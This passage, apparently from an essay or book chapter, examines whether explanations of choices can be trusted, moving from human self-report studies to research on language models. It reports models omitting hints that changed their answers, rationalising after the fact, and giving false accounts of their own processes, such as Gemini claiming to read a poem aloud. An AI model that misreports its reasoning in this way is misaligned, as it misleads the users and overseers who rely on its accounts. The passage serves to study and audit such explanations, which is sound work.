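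An investigator should ask soon after the choice, because people forget what was in front of them, and Nisbett and Wilson expect them to fill the gaps with increasingly stereotyped explanations. Even so, many of Nisbett and Wilson's own participants were wrong within seconds. Asking quickly helps people remember what they noticed, but it doesn't help them report an influence they never noticed.

Before asking why the person made the choice, the investigator should also ask what she noticed. The driver's lawyer might ask the officer what he noticed first, what he looked at next and when he decided to search. The officer may remember these things, and a recording from his car might confirm some of his answers. If he says that he saw the driver's hands shaking, but the recording shows that he ordered her out before he reached her window, her nervousness can't have been his reason. If the lawyer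 starts by asking why, the officer may settle on an explanation and then remember only what fits it.

People can leave out a real influence when asked an open question, and a question that suggests an influence can lead them to report one that didn't exist. In the study with "ocean" and "moon", students almost never mentioned the word pairs when asked an open question. When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third said that they probably had. This didn't necessarily show better self-knowledge, because for one of the words, the students who reported an influence outnumbered those the pairs could have influenced by more than two to one, and for another, nobody reported any influence.

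One way to detect unreliable reports is to ask people about something that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson showed people a film while a power saw ran in the corridor outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how people rated the film, but 55 per cent of them said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. If people report an absent influence as often as a real one, we can't use their reports to tell the two apart.

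An answer may be wrong even if someone gives it to every version of the question. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. They asked participants in every way they could think of, from tactful to blunt, whether the presence of others had affected them, and participants always said it hadn't. They may have all given the same answer because they held the same theory about helping, since people who had only heard the experiments described also thought that bystanders would make no difference.

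An investigator can help himself judge a person's explanation for her choice by asking a few outsiders what reason they would expect. If they give the same explanation, hers may still be true, but it adds little to what he could have worked out without her. An unexpected and specific answer is more informative, especially if it predicts something he can check. Suppose a tenant says she turned down a large, cheap flat because of the smell from the bakery below. He can find out whether she has turned down other flats above bakeries.

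Finally, the investigator has to consider the audience for each explanation. Historians often prefer private papers to public statements, but people keep up appearances in private too, as O'Mahoney pointed out about family letters. A minister may tell the public that she supports a war to protect a small democracy, then tell her colleagues that it is to protect trade, because she doesn't want them to think her naive. The investigator can't tell which statement is false just from knowing which one was private.

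O'Mahoney also warns that relying on private documents can be bad practice, depending on what the investigator wants to know. The minister's speeches matter more than her diary for explaining how she won the public's support. To find out why she herself supported the war, we should compare what she told each audience with what she stood to gain by saying it. A reason that embarrasses her in front of her audience is easier to believe than one they wanted to hear, whether she gives it in public or in private.

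## Asking a language model why it chose

Suppose a company uses a language model to compare job applicants. The model ranks Priya above Tom, and when the recruiter asks why, it answers that she has more relevant experience. The model learned from human text that includes many explanations of hiring decisions, so it could have justified the opposite ranking just as fluently.

Some of what models write about themselves can't be true. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's model Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini replied that it had jotted down phrases, pictured the animals on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times, though it had no means of reading anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan think it was imitating the way human writers describe their work.

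When a model explains a choice, it runs a new computation on a conversation that already contains the choice. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this computation draws on whatever produced the choice. The model may only be working out why someone would rank Priya first, which the recruiter could do herself from the same two applications. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves in much the same way.

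Models also apologise fluently for their mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to work out which answer a 17-year-old had written, then told them which it was and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model, DeepSeek V4, thanked the user at the start of 108 of its 114 explanations. In 68 it used a word such as "stereotype", often to say that it had taken a grammatical slip or an enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. It may have done so, but people who have just misjudged a writer's age tend to say the same thing, and the paper treats the explanations as plausible text, not as a record of how the models decided.

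### Reasoning before an answer and explaining it afterwards

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model writes in small pieces, each of which depends on the text before it, so its chain of thought can affect its answer. An explanation it gives after answering can't have affected that answer.

A chain of thought doesn't always affect the answer, though. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt, through the chain of thought, to the answer. If the model goes straight from the prompt to the answer, its chain of thought is a rationalisation, however well it supports the answer. Researchers can check by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful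 when a model needs it to reach the answer, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on one. We should therefore trust a chain of thought more for a long calculation than for a ranking the model could have produced at once.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looks at cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question. If the reasoning had produced the answers, we would expect it to differ too. But the reasoning mostly stayed very similar until the final step, where the model named the deciding factor. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

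In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested chains of thought and later explanations together. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they planted a sentence in the chain of thought, as if the model had written it, saying to leave Einstein out. The sentence gave either a mild reason (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name) or a hostile one (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans). Afterwards they asked the models why Einstein wasn't on the list. The table gives averages over 50 such questions.

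| | Mild reason: item still listed | Mild reason: model gave it when asked | Hostile reason: item still listed | Hostile reason: model gave it when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 71% | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 14% | 8% | 1% |

The planted sentences had a large effect on the lists, so the chain of thought did influence what the models chose. But when asked afterwards, the models usually gave some other reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. In one of the few frank answers, the model described the planted instruction, so it could apparently still see that text.

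Some of these figures may be too low, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the follow-up question even when the model had kept Einstein on its list and there was no omission to explain. If we count only the lists that left him out, DeepSeek-R1 may have given the mild reason up to 63 per cent of the time, but the hostile reason only about 7 per cent of the time. All three models were more likely to repeat a mild reason than a hostile one, much as people are. An investigator who can read the chain of thought should therefore read it before relying on the model's later explanation.

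### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and his colleagues introduced the best-known test of chains of thought in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, or example questions in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

Later versions of the test use multiple-choice questions. Researchers ask a question without a hint, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they conclude that the hint made the difference and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. The logic is the same as in the stockings study, but unlike a person, the model doesn't remember having answered the question before, so researchers can come close to a but-for test on a single choice.

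Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this test in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) gives a lower rate, well under 20 per cent. The figures may differ because the rate varies widely between hints. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models mention hints more often at first, but this soon levelled off.

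At rates like these, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that the model ignored it. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model did or did not use a hint. If the model mentions 25 per cent of the hints it uses and never claims to have used one it didn't, the absence of a mention lowers the probability that it used the hint only from 50 to 43 per cent. Under the same assumptions, a statement that it used the hint would settle the question.

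Young repeated the test on 12 newer or updated models released for anyone to run. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the answer the hint suggested. A few of these switches may have happened by chance, since he asked each question only once without a hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall 70 per cent did, but the rate ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't acknowledge the hints noticeably more often.

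The rate also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged the hint in 79 per cent of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54 per cent when it was presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, and 36 per cent when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer.

These figures depend on the method of judging them. Young also tried a method that accepted any chain of thought containing certain phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models. By that method, the rate for the professor hint was 97 per cent instead of 54. The phrase test would accept a chain of thought that mentions the professor but describes the model as having reached his answer independently. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75 per cent, nearly twice what Chen's group had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his criterion was broader and the model may have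 changed. We can't apply a rate from one study to another model or another kind of hint.

Someone who sees only the final answer is less likely to find signs of the hint. A rough keyword count found them in about 88 per cent of chains of thought but only 29 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. But final answers to multiple-choice questions are often short, and may omit the hint simply because they omit most of the reasoning.

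If the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the model may have used the hint without naming it. Or the hint may have made some argument for the suggested answer seem stronger, as position may have done in the stockings study, and that argument could still have been the model's reason. *What Would Falsify It?* argues that reading more transcripts can't show whether an explanation drew on a cause it never names, and that researchers have to look inside the model to find out.

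*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasons each time. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. The model may have a bias towards saying yes that neither chain of thought mentions.

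### Preferences that researchers put there

The hint tests show what models mention without being asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested what models can report when asked. They adapted the kind of study that Morris and colleagues ran on people choosing homes, but because their subjects were models, they could set the subjects' preferences in advance.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. Every option had five features, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each feature. The character multiplied each feature by its weight, added the results, and picked the option with the higher total. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and +90 for natural light, the flats are otherwise the same, and we score each feature from 0 to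 1. A large, dim flat with 0.8 for area and 0.3 for light scores −48 + 27, or −21. A small, bright one with 0.2 for area and 0.5 for light scores −12 + 45, or 33, so Macbeth picks the small one.

The researchers then trained two models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in all. The training examples showed only the options and the choices, not the weights. They asked each model to make 50 new choices for every character and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. The calculated weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences.

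Finally, in separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine being Macbeth and making such a choice, and to report how heavily they were weighting each feature. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights in use was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The reports accounted for only 25 to 30 per cent of the variation in the weights, but this is much more than chance would produce.

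Plunkett and colleagues could rule out several ways for the models to answer correctly without self-knowledge. Common sense wouldn't help, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer small flats as large ones. The models couldn't work out the weights by rereading their choices, because the conversations in which they reported the weights contained none. To test whether the models were reporting preferences they had kept from before training, the researchers asked the models as they were before training the same questions. Those answers had almost no correlation with the trained models' weights (0.10 and −0.01).

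Training the models to report the correct weights for half the characters improved their reports for the other half, raising the correlation to about 0.75. The correlation also rose for new characters, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The models had learned nothing about these new characters and had to rely on their own ideas of what such people would like. This result is harder to interpret because these characters' weights weren't random, so common sense could have helped.

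Plunkett and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. Training a model on Macbeth's choices may have separately taught it to choose small flats when playing Macbeth and to state that Macbeth likes small flats. In that case, the model would be reciting a stored fact without using whatever makes it choose. Its report would be accurate while it matched the model's choices, but might stay the same if something later changed how the model chose.

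### Whether reports and choices have a common source

Three studies published in 2026 bear on this objection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the training on Qwen3 models and tracked how the two abilities developed. Early in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. So a model can learn to choose by a set of weights long before it can report them.

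They then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair had learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported those preferences accurately. The researchers measured how much each part of what a model had learned mattered for choosing and for reporting. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, which suggests that accurate reports draw more than inaccurate ones on what drives the choices.

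This partly answers the objection. If a single stored preference guides both what the model picks for Macbeth and what it says about him, it doesn't matter to an investigator whether we call the report a recitation. But 0.34 is far from 1, and the result comes from one artificial task with five numerical weights. Atkinson and colleagues limit their claim to this setting.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained a model to answer the but-for question of how its answer would change if a hint were removed. The training answers came from the model's behaviour before training. But training changed that behaviour slightly, so on some questions the old and new models responded differently to the hint. A model that had only learned to imitate its training answers should still describe the old behaviour on those questions, but the trained model's explanations matched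 its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time.

The researchers found the same pattern in two other tasks. The figure was 82 per cent when the model judged people's conduct in stories told in the first or third person, and 63 per cent when it decided whether to refuse requests from users in various roles. The researchers also altered the internal states of the model that answered questions that came with hints. Changes that shifted its answer usually shifted its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89.

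This is fairly good evidence against mere imitation, although 63 per cent is not far above half. The effect also depended on training the model to keep its behaviour close to the original. When the researchers left that out, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model is aware of its own workings. The model also answered questions only about a factor that somebody had already picked out, so this kind of training wouldn't reveal a motive nobody had thought to ask about.

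*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows why accurate reports can still mislead. In a causal bypass, a report depends on something that usually accompanies the state it describes, but not on the state itself. A driver whose fuel gauge is broken might estimate her fuel from the miles she has driven since filling up. She will usually be right, but if a thief siphons off half the tank, her estimate won't change.

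The researchers trained small models to report measurements of their own internal activity, such as how active an artificial neuron was while the model read a word. They first tested the models by comparing the reports with the true values on new text. In a second test, they replaced a value while the model was running to see whether the report changed to match. With ordinary training, the models did well on the first test but mostly failed the second, because they had learned to predict the value from the text.

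When the researchers also replaced values during training and taught the models to report the replacements, most of the bypass disappeared. The models improved greatly on the second test and still did well on the first. But they couldn't report on neurons or layers they hadn't been trained on, and the activity of one neuron in a small model is far simpler than a reason for choosing an applicant. The study still gives reason for caution about Plunkett's experiment, which compares reports with choices but doesn't change a preference on its own to see whether the report changes too.

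### Putting words in a model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, altered larger models' internal states before asking about them. He first recorded the pattern of activity that went with a word such as "bread", then added it to a Claude model's activity while the model was doing something else. In one experiment, he told the model that he might insert a thought and asked whether it noticed one. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected the insertion and named the word about 20 per cent of the time, and they almost never reported an inserted thought when he had inserted nothing.

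Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this shows models observing their own states, because a model might notice only that something is odd. They got similar results from two openly available models, then added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone and instead wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. The models often reported an inserted thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

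Singh and colleagues found a simpler flaw in another kind of test, in which a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its internal activity. A basic classifier that saw only the text did at least as well as the model, so a good score doesn't show that the model used any information beyond the text. They consider the evidence for introspection insufficient, but they don't conclude that models lack the ability. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They acknowledge that Plunkett's experiment controlled well for guessing from the text, but agree that the models may have relied on stored knowledge.

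Another of Lindsey's experiments is more directly about reasons. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but he wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. The model typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident. People in the choice-blindness study, by contrast, mostly failed to notice when they received a photograph they hadn't chosen.

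Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the sentence, before the word appeared in its reply. Now the model often accepted the word as its own. Adding the pattern for some other word didn't have this effect, so interference alone doesn't explain it. Adding the "bread" pattern after the reply, when he asked the question, didn't have this effect either. This suggests that the model consulted its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant the word. If it had judged only from the conversation, which was the same with or without the added pattern, its answer wouldn't have changed.

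When it accepted the word, the model also made up a reason why "bread" had come to mind. So a model's answer to "did you mean that?" can depend on its earlier state even when its answer to "why?" is confabulated. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and were tested under unnatural conditions. He also doesn't claim to have shown that the model represents its intention *as* an intention. The model may only compare the word in its reply with a prediction left over from reading the sentence.

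### What a report has to pass

Comșa and Shanahan propose a causal criterion for introspection that doesn't require anything like human self-awareness. A model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped to cause the report. The model's account of writing the elephant poem doesn't meet this criterion, because its claim to have "read the poem aloud" most likely comes from people's descriptions of how they write.

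They contrast it with a case involving temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Gemini looked at its recent replies, found them consistent and unadventurous, and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the replies and the replies led to the estimate. Lindsey would not, because he requires the causal link to run inside the model, not through its output. It also isn't introspection in the narrower sense that requires an advantage over an outsider, because an outsider could have made the same estimate from the same replies.

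The recruiter needs to know whether the experience the model mentions is what made it rank Priya first. She can start by giving Tom as much experience as Priya, leaving the applications otherwise unchanged, and running the comparison many times. If Priya still comes first every time, experience probably didn't decide the ranking, unless something else in her application was enough on its own to put her first.

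Just as an investigator can ask outsiders about a person's choice, she can show a different model the two applications and the ranking and see whether it gives the same reason. She should also ask the first model, in a new conversation that doesn't include the ranking, what matters most when it compares applicants for this job. If it no longer mentions experience, it may have inferred that reason from the ranking.

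These steps test one explanation, but the recruiter also needs to know how often the model leaves out something that mattered. We don't normally know everything that affected a decision, so *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) suggests adding one factor whose effect we can measure. She could add the name of a famous university to some applications, see which rankings change, and check whether the explanations mention it. She should also check the explanations for rankings that stay the same, because people sometimes report influences that had no effect, like the power saw in Nisbett and Wilson's study.

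Suppose the model's explanations mention the university in 60 per cent of the rankings that the university changed and 20 per cent of those it didn't. A mention then triples the odds that the university affected the ranking, and the lack of a mention halves them. She would have to measure both rates again whenever the company changed models, and measure them separately for other factors, since a model whose explanations readily mention a university may not mention an applicant's age. If she could also alter the model's internal state, she could test for a causal bypass by changing how much weight the model gives to experience and seeing whether its report changes too.

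## Looking inside the agent

Suppose the recruiter asks an engineer to examine the model while it ranks applicants. He finds a pattern of internal activity that is strong for applicants over 50 and weak for younger ones. This shows that the model registers age, but not that age affects the ranking, because the model may register many facts about an applicant that it doesn't use to rank her. If he suppresses the pattern and older applicants move up, he has good evidence that it was lowering their rank. But he still can't say why. The model may have learned a prejudice against older people from its training text, or it may predict that they will retire soon and leave the job vacant.

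Evidence from inside an agent can support three claims: that a state is present, that it influenced the choice, and that it is correctly described as a particular motive. An investigator who has established one of these may be tempted to claim the next without separate evidence.

### Two reasons for the same gift

In 2016 Grit Hein and four colleagues published an experiment on two motives for generosity that lead to the same behaviour. They randomly assigned 34 people to two groups and induced a different motive in each. In one group, 18 people repeatedly watched a partner receive painful shocks, which tends to arouse empathy. In the other, 16 people each had a partner who gave up money to save them from shocks, which tends to arouse a wish to return the favour. For comparison, everyone also had a second partner who did nothing of note. Participants in both groups received the same number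 of shocks, so pain alone couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

The participants then chose repeatedly, while in a brain scanner, between more money for themselves and more for a partner. Both groups were more generous to the first partner than to the second, and by about the same amount. A computer program given only this increase in generosity identified a participant's group 41 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

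In the scanner, generous choices activated much the same brain regions in both groups, and a program that used the level of activity in three of these regions identified a person's group correctly only 55 per cent of the time. Hein and her colleagues then estimated how strongly activity in one region influenced activity in another. A program that used these estimates, and had learned only from the other participants, was right 68 per cent of the time. The most useful clue was the influence of the anterior insula, which responds to pain among other things, on the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. This influence was positive in people returning a favour and slightly negative in people who had watched their partner suffer.

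Accuracy rose to 77 per cent when the program used only the three most informative of seven estimates. But the researchers found this combination by trying several on the same 34 people, so it would probably be less accurate on new people.

Behaviour was also more informative than the figure of 41 per cent suggests, because that figure did not take into account how generous each person had been to the comparison partner. People who gave little to that partner became more generous after watching someone suffer, but not after receiving a favour. For people who were generous to begin with, it was the other way round. When the program was also given each person's generosity to the comparison partner, it was right 64 per cent of the time from behaviour alone, and 83 per cent from the corresponding brain data.

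The program learned to distinguish people who had watched a partner suffer from people whom a partner had helped. Its output doesn't show whether the first group gave out of concern for the partner or to relieve their own distress. Those who felt worse while watching gave more, as we would expect with either motive. Batson tried to separate the two motives by letting people leave. A program trained to distinguish only two motives will also assign one of them to everybody, including someone who is generous because the experimenters are watching.

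Random assignment gives good reason to think the treatments caused the difference in brain patterns. But nobody altered the insula's influence on the striatum to see whether people then gave less, so the pattern may accompany the motive without contributing to the choice.

A follow-up, *The neural computation of human prosocial choices in complex motivational states* (Saulin, Horn and colleagues, 2022), aroused the two motives separately and together in the same 33 women. When both motives were active, the women leaned further towards the generous option before weighing a particular choice, but they didn't weigh it any more efficiently. This tells us something about how motives combine, but the study didn't test whether the 2016 program would recognise the motives of new people. Hein also co-wrote a review, *The bright and dark sides of egoism* (Weiß, Iotzov and colleagues, 2022), which concludes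 that the evidence for separate brain networks behind selfish and empathic helping is "not yet conclusive". Most of that evidence comes from comparing studies that used different tasks, which could account for the differences.

### What activity in a brain region shows

Researchers often infer that a mental process took place from much simpler evidence: activity in a brain region that other studies found active during that process. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), calls this reverse inference. In one of his examples, researchers scanned people as they punished others who had cheated them in an economic game. The scans showed activity in the dorsal striatum, and the researchers inferred that people found it rewarding to punish cheats.

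Such an inference depends on how often the region is active when the process is absent. Bayes' rule, which we applied earlier to the shopkeeper's prices, works here too. If M is the motive and A is the activity, then

P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)]

Suppose that half of all gifts come from empathy, and that a certain brain region is active during 80 per cent of those. If it is active during only 10 per cent of other gifts, seeing it active raises the probability of empathy from 50 to 89 per cent. If it is active during 70 per cent of other gifts, the probability rises only to 53 per cent. The activity is stronger evidence of empathy in the first case because it is rarer when people give for other reasons.

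Poldrack estimated the strength of a well-known inference, from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to the use of language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19 per cent) and 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8 per cent). If we start with a 50 per cent probability that a task involves language, activity in the region raises it to 69 per cent. If we start at 10 per cent, it rises only to 20 per cent. Smaller regions gave stronger evidence. Activity in a cube 4 millimetres wide multiplied the odds that a task involved language by 4.5, compared with 1.7 for a cube ten times as wide.

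These figures are for language in general, which is much easier to classify than a motive. The database sorted experiments into broad categories such as memory, attention and reasoning, so nobody could use it to look up how often a region is active when people want to return a favour.

The 2011 *New York Times* article "You Love Your iPhone. Literally." based its claim on activity in the insula. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied that such activity could reflect any of several processes, and that studies of decision making link the insula more often to negative emotions than to positive ones. Similarly, earlier studies had linked the insula to empathy, but in Hein's experiment it was also active when people returned a favour.

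Hein's results support Poldrack's suggestion that a network of regions might be more selective than any single region, but they still provide only modest evidence about any one person. If her program is equally accurate for both groups, an accuracy of 68 per cent multiplies the odds of the motive it predicts by about 2.2, roughly as much as activity in Broca's area raises the odds that language is involved. At 77 per cent, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. I would combine this with other evidence, but I wouldn't rely on it alone to decide why somebody gave money away.

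### How a model adds two numbers

Researchers can read any internal value in a language model, change it and run the same prompt again, whereas they can seldom change one state in a person's brain without disturbing the rest. But it is hard to know what the model's values mean. As Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains, a model learns its strategies in training. Its developers don't program them directly, so they can't simply look them up.

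*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

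This account of what the model did is wrong, because it includes carrying the 1, a step the researchers didn't find. It describes how schools teach addition, and would be a good guess about how a person reached 95. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models, which represent numbers as points on a helix and seem to add them by a kind of rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

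The model was wrong about whether it had carried a 1, but the example doesn't show that it was wrong about its reasons. It was answering the question it had been asked, whichever method it used. People can't describe everything their brains do when they add either, though someone who adds on paper does know whether she carried a 1.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the researchers traced the steps in a substitute network, which they had trained to imitate the original model using parts that people can interpret. The substitute may give the same outputs for different reasons, so the researchers also test what they find on the original model. For example, when they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the tracing showed a representation of Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it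 with a representation of California in the original model, the model answered "Sacramento".

The effect of replacing Texas with California is much stronger evidence than finding that the model's internal state for Texas is active whenever it gives the right answer. That state could also be active if the model had memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin" and activated it only as a by-product, but then the replacement should have made no difference.

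### Putting an internal state into words

Tracing takes a lot of work for every prompt, so researchers have looked for methods that take less. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal states in English. One copy of the model turns a state into a short description, and another reconstructs the state from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the states.

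Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the state, not that it explains what the state does. They imagine a description that says a state occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the list of words to reconstruct the state. If so, we could replace the stated motive with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" and get an equally good reconstruction.

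Šekrst and Geld support this with a test by Fraser-Taliente's group. The reconstructions worsened more when the group deleted true statements about the text the model was reading than when it deleted false ones. But deleting a false statement on a related subject also did more harm than deleting one on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld infer that the method rewards descriptions for being near the right subject, and rewards truth only because true statements tend to be nearer. The differences were noisy, and the group didn't test the statements an investigator of motives would want to rely on, which are those about the model's own thinking.

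Fraser-Taliente's group recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. When Claude was writing a couplet, one description suggested that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a state from each version, and used the difference between the two states to alter the model's own. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. So a state inside the model influenced its choice of word, and it seems fair to describe that state as planning to write "rabbit".

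In another case, it is less certain what to call the model's internal state. The model was choosing between numbers and, according to a description of that state, even numbers earned a reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and altered the state to match, the model's choices changed. They took this as evidence that the description had revealed what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and that all three would respond to the change in the same way.

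Some of an agent's internal states may be harder to put into words than others. *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues for the claim in its title. In psychology, a global workspace makes information available to many mental processes at once, including speech. If models have something similar, a state outside the workspace might affect a model's choice without being available when the model explains that choice.

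### Where an unmentioned suggestion takes effect

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, looked inside two small models for an influence that their responses rarely mentioned. They gave the models people's accounts of moral dilemmas and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. To some prompts they added a sentence in which the user said he thought the writer was in the wrong, but was curious what the model thought. With this sentence added, agreement with an online community's verdict fell from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent for a Gemma model and from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent for a DeepSeek model. A keyword search and manual check of 500 responses from each model to prompts with the suggestion found that 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's acknowledged it, though the search may have missed some.

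A model words its response differently each time, so it is hard to tell which differences come from the suggestion. Im and colleagues therefore had the model read a finished response twice, once with the suggestion in the prompt and once without, and compared which words it was likely to write next at every point. They then trained a small add-on to imitate the suggestion's effect, and used it to find where in the text the model's internal states mattered most. Many of these places were in the question or at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks, rather than at the words most important to the argument.

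Finally, they tested these places in the original models by replacing the states there with those from the other version of the prompt. This removed 16.2 per cent of the difference between the two versions for Gemma and 19.3 per cent for DeepSeek. Replacing the same number of states at random places had a much smaller effect. So the states they found carry some of the suggestion's influence, but more than four-fifths of the difference remained.

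Im and colleagues also tried training the add-on to reproduce the model's internal states instead of its likely next words. This version matched the states better, but for DeepSeek it accounted for only 20.4 per cent of the change in the likely next words, compared with 47.8 per cent for the version trained on those words. For Gemma it could make the match with the likely next words worse. An approximation can therefore be close to an internal state and still miss what matters for behaviour. This gives some experimental support to Šekrst and Geld's worry about autoencoders, although the methods differ.

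We can't yet assume that looking inside a model is better than reading what it writes. Im and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who found that tools for reading internal states didn't help predict how a model would behave in changed circumstances, beyond what its chain of thought showed. Im and colleagues think the two kinds of evidence can complement each other, since their own method found an influence that the text usually left out.

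The method doesn't show why the suggestion had that influence. The suggestion may have made the model favor agreeing with the user, or it may have made the model read the writer's story less charitably. In one example, replacing the model's internal states with those from the prompt without the suggestion made it more likely to describe the writer as feeling "guilt" after an apology, and less likely to call him "suspicious". This looks like a change in how the model read the story, but a model that was already going to agree with the user might also choose words that supported its verdict.

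### Choosing a name for the state

To help decide between these explanations, the user could say that a stranger thought the writer was in the wrong and that he had no opinion himself. If the original suggestion worked because the model aims to agree with the user, this version should have much less effect. If it worked by making the model read the story less charitably, this version should still have an effect. Researchers could then check whether the same internal states were involved as before, which would help rule out the possibility that the new prompt had introduced another influence.

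The engineer who found a pattern for applicants over 50 could similarly have the model rank people for a six-month contract, where retirement plans hardly matter. If suppressing the pattern no longer helps older applicants, the model was probably using age to predict how long they would stay. If suppressing it helps them just as much, we have more reason to call the pattern a prejudice.

When we attribute a motive to an agent, we imply something about what it would do in other circumstances, so observing a single choice can't fully justify the attribution, even if we look inside the agent. A scan might show that a man is delighted to see his colleague at the gym every Tuesday. But if she switches to Thursdays and he keeps coming on Tuesdays, though nothing prevents him from switching too, we should doubt that he came to see her.

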